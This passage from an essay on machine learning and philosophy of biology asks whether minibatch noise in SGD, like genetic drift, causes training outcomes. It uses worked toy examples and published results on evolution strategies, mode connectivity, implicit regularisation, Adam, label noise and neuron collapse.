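Hoy and colleagues derive this formula and find that it fits the movement of real models closely. They trained one model on four tasks in turn, for 100 steps each, with α = 0.00075 and N = 30. Taking d as 4 billion gives the following distances from the original model:

| Steps | Formula | ES, measured | GRPO, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.2 |
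| 300 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.7 |
| 400 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.8 |

The model learned the tasks even though almost all of its movement is what a random walk would produce. This is possible because the squares of perpendicular distances add, so a useful movement much shorter than the random one barely changes the total. If the first 100 steps included a useful movement of length 10, ten times GRPO's whole movement, the total would rise only from 86.6 to 87.2.

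This random movement resembles genetic drift more closely than minibatch noise does. It comes from the limited number of copies, N, its variance falls as 1/N, and it does not depend on task performance. But the copies leave no descendants, so it is not drift in the biological sense.

Parameter changes that don't affect performance on the training task may still affect performance on other tasks. Over the four tasks, the ES model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's rose to 78.3%. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also found that ES models lost earlier skills. It attributes the loss to the size of the parameter changes, which it reports were about 1,000 times as large as GRPO's.

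Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. They found that the gains on the training task came from a small share of the parameter changes, the larger ones, and that ES models largely kept their other abilities with suitable settings. They think the earlier models forgot because of overfitting to small training sets. Hoy and colleagues used only 200 training examples per task, so their MMLU result fits either explanation. But they also moved a model in random directions without training it, and its performance on other tasks fell much as it did along the ES direction. This suggests that random movement can do damage by itself if it goes far enough.

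## Causation: the arguments for and against treating noise as a cause

Replacing minibatches with the full gradient can change where training ends. In the quadratic example with a learning rate of 1.5, it reduces the variance of θ across runs from 3 to 0. Whether the noise caused that variance depends on what counts as a cause. Philosophers of biology have argued about the same question about genetic drift since 2002.

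Causalists hold that selection and drift cause populations to change. Statisticalists hold that only events in the lives of individual organisms, such as eating, fighting, mating and dying, cause anything, and that "selection" and "drift" summarise the statistics of those events. Pence, in *The Causal Structure of Natural Selection*, traces the causalist view to Elliott Sober's 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*. The statisticalist view began with two 2002 papers, one by Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and André Ariew, and the other by Mohan Matthen and Ariew. Pence thinks the debate has stagnated, partly because the two sides have been talking past each other.

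### Drift as what a theory leaves out

Statisticalists treat drift as the difference between the predicted and actual results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walsh, Lewens and Ariew define it by outcome alone. They argue that a lightning strike is the same kind of event as those biologists count as selection, so drift isn't a separate kind of process.

Matthen and Ariew imagine two similar populations under the same selective pressures. One trait takes over in the first population and the alternative in the second. They argue that the same set-up explains both results, just as the same fair coin explains two heads in one series of ten tosses and four in another. On their view, the less likely result needs no extra cause.

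Matthen, in *Drift and “Statistically Abstractive Explanation”*, attributes the uncertainty to details that a theory leaves out. He imagines an economist who studies how price changes affect demand. She finds that some shoppers will tolerate a higher price depending on the colour of the price ticket and the light in the shop. She considers these effects irrelevant to economics, so she averages over them. Her predictions become uncertain only because she chose to leave these effects out. Matthen thinks drift arises in the same way, when a theory of selection leaves out details such as which tree each moth happened to sit on, and a theorist's choice to ignore such details can't create a new force.

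Matthen also argues that drift would be a very odd force. Biologists say drift is weak in large populations. But if a fire killed a large gathering of dark moths in a large population and the light moths then took over, this weak force would have moved more moths than a strong one could move in a small population. Defenders can reply that drift concerns proportions, not absolute numbers. But physical forces don't work like that, since moving 1% of a whale takes more force than moving a whole flea.

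Another of Matthen's examples comes from Stephen Jay Gould. A parasite wipes out five of ten plant species at random. Gould attributes this to drift because ten is a small number of species. But the ten species contain millions of plants, and drift should be negligible in a population that large. The parasite attacks the species only by attacking the plants, so it is hard to see how drift could be a single force that is strong among the species and weak among the plants.

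The economist example can also be read causally. If every shop installed the same lamps and used the same tickets, sales would vary less from shop to shop, so the things she ignores affect the variation. Matthen can accept this, since he denies only that drift is a cause in addition to the ignored ones. The remaining disagreement is whether the *amount* of ignored variation can itself be a cause.

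### Changing the number of founders

Reisman and Forber (2004), in *Manipulation and the Causes of Evolution*, argue that genetic drift can be a cause of evolution. By their test, A is a cause of B if you can systematically manipulate A to bring about a change in B. The published version adds that the manipulation must be "appropriately controlled". Reisman and Forber take the idea from James Woodward's theory of causation and apply it to a fruit-fly experiment that Theodosius Dobzhansky and Olga Pavlovsky published in 1957.

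Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky crossed flies from Texas and California that carried different forms of one chromosome, so each form started with a share of about one half. They founded ten populations with 4,000 flies each and ten with 20 each. The small populations soon grew to the size of the others, so the two groups differed mainly in their number of founders. After about a year and a half, the share of the Texas form had fallen in all 20 populations, which points to selection. But the share ranged from about 20% to 35% in the populations with many founders, and from about 16% to 47% in those with few.

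Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky found that reducing the number of founders made the results of their experiment more variable. Reisman and Forber conclude from this that drift is a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia questions whether the experiment manipulated drift, because it changed the population size, which is not a process. A more direct test would change how the sampling works, such as by making it depend on the organisms' traits.

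Another objection is that the experiment may have changed selection too. Twenty flies carry 40 copies of the chromosome, so sampling alone would give the starting shares a standard deviation of about 7.9 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for 4,000 flies. But the founders also carried a sample of other genes, which Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky thought affected how selection acted on the chromosome in each population.

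Walsh raised a general form of this worry with Robert Northcott, who discusses it in *Walsh on Causes and Evolution* (2010). On Woodward's theory, one must be able to change a cause "cleanly", without also changing the other causes under study. Drift fails this condition if nobody can change it without changing selection. Northcott replies that Reisman and Forber think clean interventions are possible, and that critics such as Nancy Cartwright reject the condition because many genuine causes don't meet it.

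In *Can There Be Stochastic Evolutionary Causes?*, Forber and Reisman (2007) argue that drift passes the manipulation test, though they acknowledge that someone could accept the test and still doubt that drift passes it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Pierrick Bourrat accepts that evolution has causes but prefers to look for them in individuals. Woodward holds that a causal relationship explains more if it stays the same when background conditions change. Bourrat argues that relationships between individual-level variables are more stable in this sense than relationships between population-level variables. He makes an exception where drift depends on events that are truly indeterministic.

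### Strong in the parts, weak in the whole

Walsh's 2007 argument against causalism uses 100 tosses of a fair coin. The share of heads has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the same tosses are divided into ten groups of ten, the share in each group has a standard deviation of 16 points. By analogy, drift is weak in the whole population but strong in every part of it, even though the whole is just the parts taken together. Walsh assumes that whether one thing causes another doesn't depend on how they are described. Drift's strength does depend on whether the population is described as a whole or as separate parts, so he concludes that drift isn't a cause.

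Minibatch noise raises the same puzzle. In the four-example network, the noise is large when we describe training one step at a time, but it cancels when we describe the whole epoch, except for the effect of θ moving between the two batches.

Northcott replies that a cause's strength in a whole group need not be the sum or average of its strength in the parts. He imagines a pharaoh who watches labourers push a rock and is annoyed when some push harder than others. Suppose two push with a force of 10 and two with a force of 20. The variance is zero within each equal pair but 25 among all four, and the variation among the four still causes the pharaoh's annoyance.

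Northcott also says that the labourers' variance could be high in every subgroup and low overall. This is wrong because the variance of a whole group is never lower than the average variance within its parts. The standard deviation in the coin-toss example does behave this way, because it describes a group's share of heads and not the differences between individual tosses. His general point about adding up still holds.

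Northcott's other reply is that the two descriptions raise different questions: why groups of ten so often stray far from five heads, and why the full hundred stays close to fifty. Different questions can have different causal explanations without contradiction. On one view he discusses, a causal explanation always involves a contrast: this cause *rather than* that one explains this result *rather than* that one. A different description may therefore involve a different contrast.

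Northcott concludes that the dispute is about causation and explanation, not biology. Walsh himself wrote that the only apparent difference between the two sides is whether they call certain statistical parameters causes, and he accepts that the parameters meet most of the usual criteria for being causes. Northcott therefore thinks statisticalists must either defend a different theory of causation or give up their position.

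Otsuka (2016), in *A critical review of the statisticalist debate*, argues that both sides rely too much on conceptual analysis. He distinguishes three ways a theory can be causal: it may start from causal assumptions, it may require causal information to apply, or its explanations may refer to causes. Statisticalists point to results such as the Price equation, which follows from algebra alone. Otsuka replies that many other standard equations of population genetics follow from explicit assumptions about how genes affect traits and how traits affect the number of offspring.

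Theories of SGD noise are fairly clearly causal by Otsuka's criteria. The formula for the variance of a minibatch average is ordinary sampling theory and applies to coloured balls as well as to gradients. Predicting where training will go also requires the examples' gradients at each θ, which describe how each example's loss would change if someone changed the parameters.

### The argument for minibatch noise

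Applied to SGD, the manipulation argument has three premises:

1. A researcher can set the batch size or the order of the data while keeping the data, the loss and the network's architecture fixed.
2. Doing so changes which networks training produces, or how often it produces them.
3. If changing something in this way changes the results, it is a cause of those results.

A small example illustrates the argument. Suppose a network has one parameter and two equally good minima, at θ = −1 and θ = 1, separated by a ridge at 0. Training starts at θ = 0.1, where the gradients for the four training examples are 2.9, −0.1, −1.1 and −2.1. Their mean is −0.1, so with a learning rate of 0.1, a full-batch step moves θ to 0.11, and further steps take it to 1.

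Now let only the first step use a minibatch of two examples. The batch with gradients 2.9 and −0.1 has an average of 1.4, which moves θ to −0.04. This is on the other side of the ridge, so full-batch training then takes the network to −1. The other five possible batches all leave θ to the right of the ridge, so those runs end at 1. The share of runs that end at −1 depends on the size of the first batch:

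| Size of first batch | Share of runs ending at −1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 0% |
| 4 (full batch) | 0% |

The example uses both kinds of manipulation. Changing the order of the data changes which batch comes first and therefore where a particular run ends, while changing the batch size changes how often runs end at each minimum. The two manipulations support different causal claims because data order determines the particular errors in a run and batch size determines their typical size.

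### What else changes with the batch size

In ordinary training, a researcher who compares two batch sizes can hold either the number of steps or the number of epochs fixed, but not both, because the number of steps times the batch size equals the number of epochs times the number of examples. Summers and Dinneen's 500 epochs with batches of 512 took nearly 49,000 steps. With batches of 4,096, the same number of epochs would take about 6,100 steps, and the same number of steps would amount to about 4,000 epochs.

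Researchers must also decide how to set the learning rate. They can use the same rate with and without noise, as Li and colleagues did, or find the best rate for each. Using the same rate isolates the effect of the noise at that rate. Tuning each method separately tests whether the noise offers anything that a different learning rate couldn't. Noise might make a large difference in one comparison and none in the other.

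Batch size can affect what the network computes. Batch normalisation, a common component of image classifiers, rescales each signal using its average and spread over the current minibatch. An example's gradient then depends on which other examples are in the minibatch, so the minibatch gradient may not equal the full gradient on average.

These problems count against using batch size as a stand-in for noise, but researchers have better options than Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky did. Mori and Ueda's weighted pair of minibatches changes only the noise. In the example with the ridge, suppose the first step uses two independent batches of two, with weights α and 1 − α:

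| Weight α | Noise variance, relative to one batch | Share of runs ending at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% |
| 1 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 5 | 36% |

Only the weights differ between the rows, so this is close to the clean intervention that Woodward's theory requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia's objection to the fruit-fly experiment is that it changed population size and not drift. The parallel objection doesn't apply here, because the researcher changes the noise itself.

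### Errors that average zero

Minibatch errors average to zero, so one might expect their effects to cancel. Sober faced a similar problem with genetic drift, which has a size but no definite direction, and called it "a force of a different color". Christopher Stephens replied that drift does have a direction, because it tends to remove genetic variation. Robert Brandon objected that we can't tell from this which variant will disappear. In an earlier paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, Pence points out that physicists already accept forces with random directions, as in Brownian motion.

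Direction matters less once one separates causes from forces. In the example with the ridge, the errors in the first step average exactly zero, so the average position after that step is 0.11 with or without noise. But the average final position is 1 without noise and 0.67 with batches of two. This is because the ridge turns a small difference in position into a large one, while errors to the right don't change where a run ends.

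Noise can cause runs to change sides without making either minimum more common overall. If training starts at θ = −0.1 with errors of the same sizes, one run in six crosses the ridge the other way. Over equal numbers of starts on each side, the crossings balance.

### Whether the batches do all the work

A statisticalist could accept all these calculations and still object that the batch, not the noise, changed the network's weights. On this view, once we list every batch in the run, nothing is left for "noise" to cause. Grimmer's claim that drift is bookkeeping has a similar motivation.

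This is right in that noise is not an extra push in addition to the batches. But noise is relevant to why the run ended at −1 rather than at 1. The run ended there because it followed the batch gradient of 1.4 rather than the full gradient of −0.1, and the noise is the difference between these two gradients. The full gradient is not relevant to why the run ended at −1 rather than where a different batch would have taken it, which is a different comparison.

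Bourrat's argument about stability strengthens the objection. A complete list of batches determines the final network exactly if the starting parameters and the arithmetic are the same. But the effect of a given batch size depends on the learning rate, the data and the architecture. Bourrat's exception for indeterministic events doesn't help defenders of noise, because a pseudo-random generator is deterministic.

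But the list of batches, which explains the path of one run, is a poor explanation of results across many runs. A new seed changes every entry in the list, yet about one run in six still ends at −1. The noise variance explains why this share stays the same across sets of seeds and why it falls when the batches get larger. Which explanation is more stable therefore depends on whether we want to explain one run or many.

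Noise variance is a property of the set-up, not an event, but people often cite such properties as causes. If a road is icy all winter, the ice can explain why it has more accidents than other roads, even though each accident also has its own sequence of events. On Woodward's theory, causes are variables that someone could set to different values, and noise variance is one. Anyone who thinks only events can be causes would need to restrict the claim that noise is a cause to the errors of particular batches, which occur at definite steps.

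### One run, many runs and necessity

The claim that noise caused the *spread* of results is about many runs. In the ridge example, one run in six ends at −1 with minibatches and none do with the full gradient, which is enough to establish the claim.

A claim about a *particular* run needs a different comparison. The run that ended at −1 would have ended at 1 without noise, so noise caused that result. Noise in the other five runs changed their paths but not the minimum they reached, since they would have ended at 1 without it. A researcher who has only a finished network can't tell whether noise changed the minimum. The direct test is to restart from a saved point with the same settings and use the full gradient. Removing the error from only one batch can mislead in a long run, because a later error might have carried the network over the ridge instead.

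The claim that noise is a cause is also easy to make trivial. Full-batch training almost never produces exactly the same parameters as SGD, so noise is a cause of the exact parameters that nearly every run ends with, but so is rounding error. An interesting claim has to be about a broader feature of the result, such as which minimum the network reached or which answers it gives.

Noise can be a cause without being necessary. A run that starts at θ = −0.1 reaches the minimum at −1 without any noise. Reaching the same kind of network without noise refutes only the claim that noise was necessary, as with Grimmer's test for drift.

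A further question is how much of a result is due to noise. In the run that crossed the ridge, θ moved by −1.1, from 0.1 to −1. The error in the first batch contributed −0.15 and the full gradient contributed the remaining −0.95. The gradient therefore accounted for 86% of the distance, but without the noise it would have moved θ the other way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Hayley Clatterbuck, Elliott Sober and Richard Lewontin make a related point about evolution. They say that asking whether selection or drift contributed more is like asking whether four heads in ten tosses were due to the fairness of the coin or to the number of tosses.

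### Copies trained on different data orders

Real networks have no visible ridge, so researchers need some other way to tell whether two runs ended in different places. Jonathan Frankle, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) developed one in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training the copies with different data orders and different random augmentation. They then measured the error of networks on the straight line between the two results. If w₁ and w₂ are the final parameters, a point on this line is

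(1 − a)w₁ + aw₂, with a between 0 and 1

If the error stays low all along the line, the two networks are linearly connected. Frankle and colleagues compared the highest error on the line with the average error at its two ends and called the network stable if the difference was less than two percentage points.

A small network for recognising handwritten digits was stable from the start. Larger image classifiers were not, but became stable early in training:

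| Network and data | When it became stable |
|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3% of training |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% of training |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 17% of training |

ImageNet is a much larger set of photographs than CIFAR-10, and its usual version has more than a million training images. These networks are old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

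The experiment supports the premise that changing the data order can change more about the outcome than the exact parameters. Random choices affect which linearly connected region the network reaches only until the network becomes stable. Later choices still affect the network, and two networks in the same region can give different answers, which fits the variation that Summers and Dinneen found among runs that diverged late.

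The experiment is weaker evidence about minibatch noise specifically, because the copies also differed in their augmentation. Kwok and colleagues also produced such barriers by changing a single weight, so the instability doesn't require different minibatch errors, although those errors can trigger it. A trigger is still a cause under the manipulation test, just as a slight draught can cause a balanced pencil to fall to the left. But it doesn't have to make one direction more likely than another over many trials.

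Experiments with language models suggest that the regions can differ in ways that matter. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. On sentence pairs that swapped the subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

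*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) applied Frankle and colleagues' method to fine-tuned text classifiers. Although the models had started from the same pretrained network, they fell into clusters that were linearly connected internally but separated from one another by large barriers. On unfamiliar sentences, models in one cluster behaved as though they largely ignored word order, while those in another relied on rules of thumb about syntax.

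McCoy and colleagues varied the starting weights of BERT's final layer as well as the data order, so their experiment doesn't show that data order alone caused the differences. Dodge and colleagues varied the two separately, so their BERT runs are better evidence that data order can affect how well a fine-tuned model performs. Those runs don't show what would happen with less noise, because they all used minibatches.

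## How noise can favour one solution over another of equal loss

In the ridge example, noise moved some runs from one minimum to the other, but when equal numbers of runs started on each side, as many crossed one way as the other. To make one solution more common, noise has to act differently at different solutions. It can do this even though its errors average zero, because where a run ends up often depends on the square of an error or on a product of many random factors. For example, errors of +1 and −1 average 0, but their squares average 1.

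### Solutions that small batches leave

Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, asked which solutions SGD can stay at. Suppose a network with one parameter fits every training example perfectly at θ = 0. Near that point, example i has a loss of about ½hᵢθ², where hᵢ is the example's curvature, so its gradient is hᵢθ. If the average curvature in the batch is h_B, one step gives

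θ′ = (1 − ηh_B)θ

Let a be the mean of all the examples' curvatures and s² their variance. The minibatch noise is (h_B − a)θ, which is zero at the solution and grows with the distance from it. Averaged over batches, the new position is (1 − ηa)θ, exactly where a full-batch step would go. The average squared distance does depend on the noise:

average of θ′² = [(1 − ηa)² + η²s²/B]θ²

The term 1/B applies when a batch can contain the same example more than once. For batches drawn without repeats, it becomes (N − B)/(B(N − 1)). If the factor in square brackets is above 1, the mean squared distance grows at every step.

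Take η = 0.5 and two solutions, both with zero loss and a mean curvature of 3. At the "even" solution, every example has curvature 3. At the "uneven" one, half the examples have curvature 0 and half have 6, so s² = 9. The factors are:

| Batch size | Even solution | Uneven solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.375 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| Full batch | 0.25 | 0.25 |

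When each batch is a single example, an example with curvature 0 leaves θ unchanged at the uneven solution, and one with curvature 6 multiplies it by −2, so no step brings the network closer. A run that starts 0.001 away doubles its distance about ten times in 20 steps and ends up about 1 away. At the even solution, every step halves the distance.

Here noise makes training favour one of two solutions, when full-batch training would favour neither. It also supplies variants in a loose sense, since a run that has left the uneven solution keeps moving until it reaches one where it can stay.

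The effect needs large steps as well as noise. At η = 0.1, a step on an example with curvature 6 multiplies θ by 0.4, so SGD can stay at the uneven solution whatever the batch size. With single-example batches, SGD starts to leave that solution when the learning rate exceeds 1/3. Full-batch training leaves both solutions at the same threshold, a learning rate of 2/3, so no learning rate makes it favour the even one.

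### The average run and the typical run

The mean squared distance can be misleading because a few extreme runs may dominate it. With batches of two at the uneven solution, half the batches halve the distance, a quarter double it, and a quarter leave it unchanged. In a typical run, the distance therefore halves every four steps. The mean squared distance still grows by 37.5% per step because a few runs draw many steep batches.

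*Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) judges stability by the typical run. It uses the Lyapunov exponent, which is the long-run average of the logarithm of the factor by which each training step multiplies the distance to a point. The paper proves that SGD is "probabilistically stable" at that point if and only if the exponent is negative. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) calls a negative exponent "the correct generalization" of the stability condition for full-batch training.

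By this criterion, SGD with batches of two is stable at the uneven solution, although it fails Wu and colleagues' condition. Some runs will still leave the solution. If the edge of the region where the approximation holds is 128 times as far from the solution as the starting point is, a run has a 1 in 128 chance of ever reaching that edge. With batches of one, SGD fails both criteria.

Wu and colleagues derived two simpler limits that a solution must meet, a ≤ 2/η and (for batches much smaller than the dataset) s ≤ √B/η. They tested the limits on small image classifiers trained on about 1,000 images. On CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 0.01, full-batch training found solutions with s of about 350, while training with batches of four found solutions with s of about 100, within the limit of 200 for that batch size.

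They also restarted training from a solution that full-batch training had found at a learning rate of η = 0.1, where s was 51.7. The limit on s is 10 for single examples, 20 for batches of four and about 100 for batches of 100. As predicted, SGD left the solution at the two smaller batch sizes and stayed at the largest. This is good evidence that noise drove the network out, because the runs started from the same parameters and used the same learning rate.

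In practice, a large learning rate may have much of the same effect on which solution training selects, even without noise. Full-batch solutions had a mean curvature just under the limit of 2/η (3.9 against 4 at η = 0.5, for example), so raising the learning rate forced training towards flatter ones. In these networks, s was roughly proportional to the mean curvature, so flatter solutions were usually more even too. The theory does not predict this proportionality, which fails in the worked example.

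The theory also predicts only which solutions SGD can stay at, not which of them it will reach. It assumes that the solution fits the training data perfectly and that the loss is roughly quadratic near it. The usual loss for classifiers flattens out as the fit improves, so Wu and colleagues used squared error instead.

### A penalty on disagreement between batches

Noise can also move a network steadily in one direction when the steps are small. Suppose two training examples have losses 1 + ½θ² and 1 − ½θ². Their average is 1 at every θ between −1 and 1, so the full gradient is zero and full-batch training never changes θ. But the gradients of the individual examples are θ and −θ, which differ more the further θ is from zero.

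SGD with single examples multiplies θ by 1 − η for one example and by 1 + η for the other. After an epoch, in either order, the result is

θ′ = (1 − η²)θ

At η = 0.1, each epoch brings θ 1% closer to zero, and after 100 epochs it is 37% of its starting value. All these points have the same loss, and SGD moves toward the one where the examples agree.

In general, this happens because each batch changes θ before the program computes the next batch's gradient. Call the gradients of two batches g₁ and g₂. If batch 1 comes first, its change to θ adds η²g₁ times the slope of g₂ to the value of θ at the end of the epoch. In the opposite order, the extra term is η²g₂ times the slope of g₁. These terms average to ½η² times the slope of the product g₁g₂, so training moves θ towards values where the product is larger. In the example, the product is −θ², which is largest at θ = 0.

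Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend this to any number of batches and parameters. They show that the average result of an epoch stays close to a smooth descent on the modified loss

L + (η/4)‖g‖² + (η/4B) × v × (N − B)/(N − 1)

where v is again the total variance of the individual examples' gradients. As in the formula for SGD with momentum, only the last term comes from the minibatches. The middle term is zero at every minimum of L, so it cannot separate two minima of equal loss. The last term can, if the examples' gradients conflict more at one minimum than at the other.

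This kind of discrimination doesn't require randomness. In the two-example case, both orders give the same result. More generally, Smith and colleagues point out that if a program went through its batches in a fixed order and then in reverse, that single run would follow the modified loss to the accuracy of their approximation.

Smith and colleagues added the penalty explicitly to the loss of an image classifier, which they trained at one-eighth of the best learning rate. Test accuracy rose, and the penalty worked best when its strength equalled the best learning rate for ordinary SGD, as the formula suggests. They still trained with minibatches, so the experiment supports the formula but doesn't show that a run without noise would do as well.

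Smith and colleagues also tested their account against the one based on effective temperature. They took n small steps on each minibatch instead of one large step. To a first approximation, this leaves the temperature unchanged but divides the penalty by n. With the learning rate tuned for each n, test accuracy fell from 93.5% with one step to 88.8% with 16. If temperature determined test accuracy, both settings should have scored about the same.

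The derivation assumes that the learning rate times the number of batches in an epoch is small, which Smith and colleagues call "an extreme approximation". With 50,000 images in batches of 32, an epoch has more than 1,500 batches. The derivation also excludes the overshooting that drives SGD away from uneven solutions. At any solution that fits every example, all the gradients are zero, so the penalty is zero too. The penalty can influence which perfect fit a network approaches, but it does not push the network away from one it has reached.

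### Why Adam differs

SGD with momentum has a modified loss in which the memory of past gradients and the minibatch noise both favour flat regions. In Adam, the two can pull in opposite directions. Cattaneo and Shigida find that in full-batch training, Adam's memory adds a term proportional to

β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂)

times the slope of the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which serves as a measure of sharpness. A positive coefficient penalises sharp regions, and a negative one favours them. At Adam's default settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the coefficient is 9 − 999 = −990. At β₂ = 0.95, a common choice for large language models, it is −10.

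Minibatch noise adds terms that oppose this pull towards sharpness. The balance between the two depends on the ratio v/‖g‖², known as the simple noise scale. This is roughly the batch size at which the variance of the minibatch noise equals the squared length of the full gradient. With β₁ fixed at 0.9, a larger β₂ should switch from favouring flatness to favouring sharpness at a batch size of about twice this scale. For instance, if v is 1,000 times ‖g‖², the switch should occur at a batch size of about 2,000.

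Removing the noise from SGD weakens a preference for flat solutions, whereas removing it from Adam can leave a preference for sharp ones. In both cases, the noise favours one solution over another through its average effect. In Adam, setting β₁ equal to β₂ can have part of the same effect without noise, because it makes the full-batch term zero.

The prediction covers only the direction of the effect. Cattaneo and Shigida derive it by replacing each parameter's noise-to-gradient ratio with a single average and dropping several smaller terms. In their single-pass test, they trained language models with 280 million parameters on the same amount of text at both batch sizes. The large-batch models therefore took fewer steps, so the noise was not the only difference.

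### Adding errors to the labels

Unlike minibatch noise, label noise does not vanish when a network fits every example, because the program adds a fresh random error to the correct answers at every step. In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) found that, with squared error and near a perfect fit, label noise acts as a penalty on how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. The penalty is the squared length of the gradient of the output (not the loss), summed over the examples.

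A network with two parameters shows how this works. Its output is w₁w₂ and the correct answer is 1, so w₁ = w₂ = 1 is a perfect fit, and so is w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0.5. Let r be the output minus the label, including the label's random error. A step on the loss ½r² subtracts ηrw₂ from w₁ and ηrw₁ from w₂. The difference between the squares then changes by an exact rule:

w₁′² − w₂′² = (1 − η²r²)(w₁² − w₂²)

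The sign of r has dropped out, so errors in either direction shrink the imbalance and cannot cancel. With a learning rate of 0.1 and label errors of ±0.5, the imbalance falls by at least 0.25% per step on average. A run that starts at (2, 0.5) has, on average, at most 8% of its imbalance left after 1,000 steps. The noise has moved it along a valley of perfect fits, all with equal loss, towards (1, 1), where Blanc and colleagues' penalty, w₁² + w₂², is 2, down from 4.25 at the start.

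The same rule holds in full-batch training without label noise, where r is the error of the fit. At a small learning rate, r soon reaches zero and the imbalance remains. At learning rates above 2/4.25, or about 0.47, training overshoots and cannot settle at (2, 0.5). The overshooting keeps r away from zero, which shrinks the imbalance until the network reaches a solution where it can settle. At η = 0.6, that is any perfect fit with w₁² + w₂² below 3.33. A large learning rate therefore reproduces part of the noise's effect, and a weak explicit penalty on w₁² + w₂² would take the network close to (1, 1).

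Label noise can also stop a network from fitting its training data. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, analyse data in which each example combines a signal that reveals the class with random values that a network can memorise. They consider the low-signal case, in which the signal's strength relative to the random values is at most about 1/√N. All training is full-batch, but one version flips a small random share of the labels at each step.

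For a two-layer network, Huang and colleagues prove that ordinary full-batch training makes the training loss arbitrarily low while the test error stays at least 24%. With flipped labels, the training loss stays well above zero, but the test error becomes very small if the examples have enough dimensions.

The flips limit memorisation because of how the usual classification loss treats confidence. As the network grows more confident about an example, a correct label pushes it less and a flipped label pushes it back harder. If z is the log-odds that the network gives the correct class and p is the share of flipped labels, the average pushes balance when

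(1 − p)/(1 + e^z) = p/(1 + e^(−z))

which gives z = ln((1 − p)/p). At p = 0.1, z is about 2.2, or 90% confidence. The random part of each example is its own, so memorising it runs into this limit one example at a time. The signal is common to all the examples, so a few flips at each step hardly disturb its growth.

In a simulation with 200 training examples and 10% of labels flipped, the training loss stayed around 0.5 while test accuracy kept rising. Without label flipping, the loss fell almost to zero and the network did poorly on new examples.

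This is a different effect from the one in the valley, since the two methods end with different training losses. The balance at 90% also doesn't need randomness, because label smoothing, which trains the network towards a fixed confidence below 100%, has the same average gradient as label noise. Huang and colleagues caution that label smoothing and label noise may still train the network differently, because equal average gradients don't guarantee similar paths. Neither result is direct evidence about minibatch noise, because a researcher has to add label noise on purpose.

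### Collapse to simpler networks

Some of the parameter values that attract SGD are not minima of the loss. If two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, every example gives them the same gradients, so they stay identical whichever batches come next. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, call the set of parameter values where the two neurons match an invariant set. For most common types of neuron, the parameter values where all of a neuron's weights are zero form another. A network in either set computes a function that a smaller network could compute.

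Let θ be the difference between two neurons, so that θ = 0 when they are identical. Suppose the loss has curvature 5 at θ = 0 on half the examples and −6 on the other half. The mean curvature is −0.5, so θ = 0 is a maximum of the loss. With learning rate η = 0.1, a full-batch step multiplies θ by 1.05, so after 100 steps θ is about 130 times its initial value.

A single-example step multiplies θ by 0.5 or by 1.6. These factors also average 1.05, but one step of each kind multiplies θ by 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. In a typical run, 100 steps contain about 50 of each, and θ shrinks to about a hundred-thousandth of its starting value. The average over all runs still grows as it does in full-batch training, because of a few runs in which 1.6 comes up unusually often.

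Chen and colleagues derive the condition from the continuous model of SGD. With one parameter and the notation used for the uneven solution, an invariant point attracts typical runs if

a > −ηs²/(2B)

In this example s is 5.5, so the right-hand side is about −1.5/B. The point attracts runs at batch sizes up to 3 and repels them from 4 upwards, and multiplying out the discrete steps gives the same result. The noise favours a simpler structure rather than a lower loss, and the network here ends at a higher training loss than full-batch training would reach.

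Raising the learning rate in full-batch training can't reproduce this, because each step multiplies θ by 1 + 0.5η, which is above 1 at every η. Adding an explicit penalty of ½cθ² to the loss, with c above 0.5, can reproduce it by turning the maximum at zero into a minimum.

Chen and colleagues use a simple linear network to show how collapse could improve generalisation. The network learns to imitate another network from noisy examples. Under several assumptions about the data, the noise and the starting weights, it never learns a pattern whose strength in the data is below ηζ²/2, where η is the learning rate and ζ is the size of the gradient noise. If ζ² is 10 and η is 0.1, this threshold is 0.5, so the network learns a pattern of strength 0.8 and ignores one of strength 0.3. Lowering η to 0.01 reduces the threshold to 0.05. The network can then learn the weaker pattern, but this takes a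 long time because the pattern's weights start very close to zero. Ignoring weak patterns improves generalisation if they are mostly accidents of the training sample.

Two larger image classifiers developed clusters of nearly identical neurons. Training at a higher learning rate, or for longer at a high rate, usually left fewer distinct neurons. But changing the batch size had "complex" effects, although in the theory the learning rate and batch size both matter through the ratio η/B. A higher learning rate also changes much more than the noise, so these experiments show that networks collapse, but not that minibatch noise is the reason.

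### Noise that only adds length

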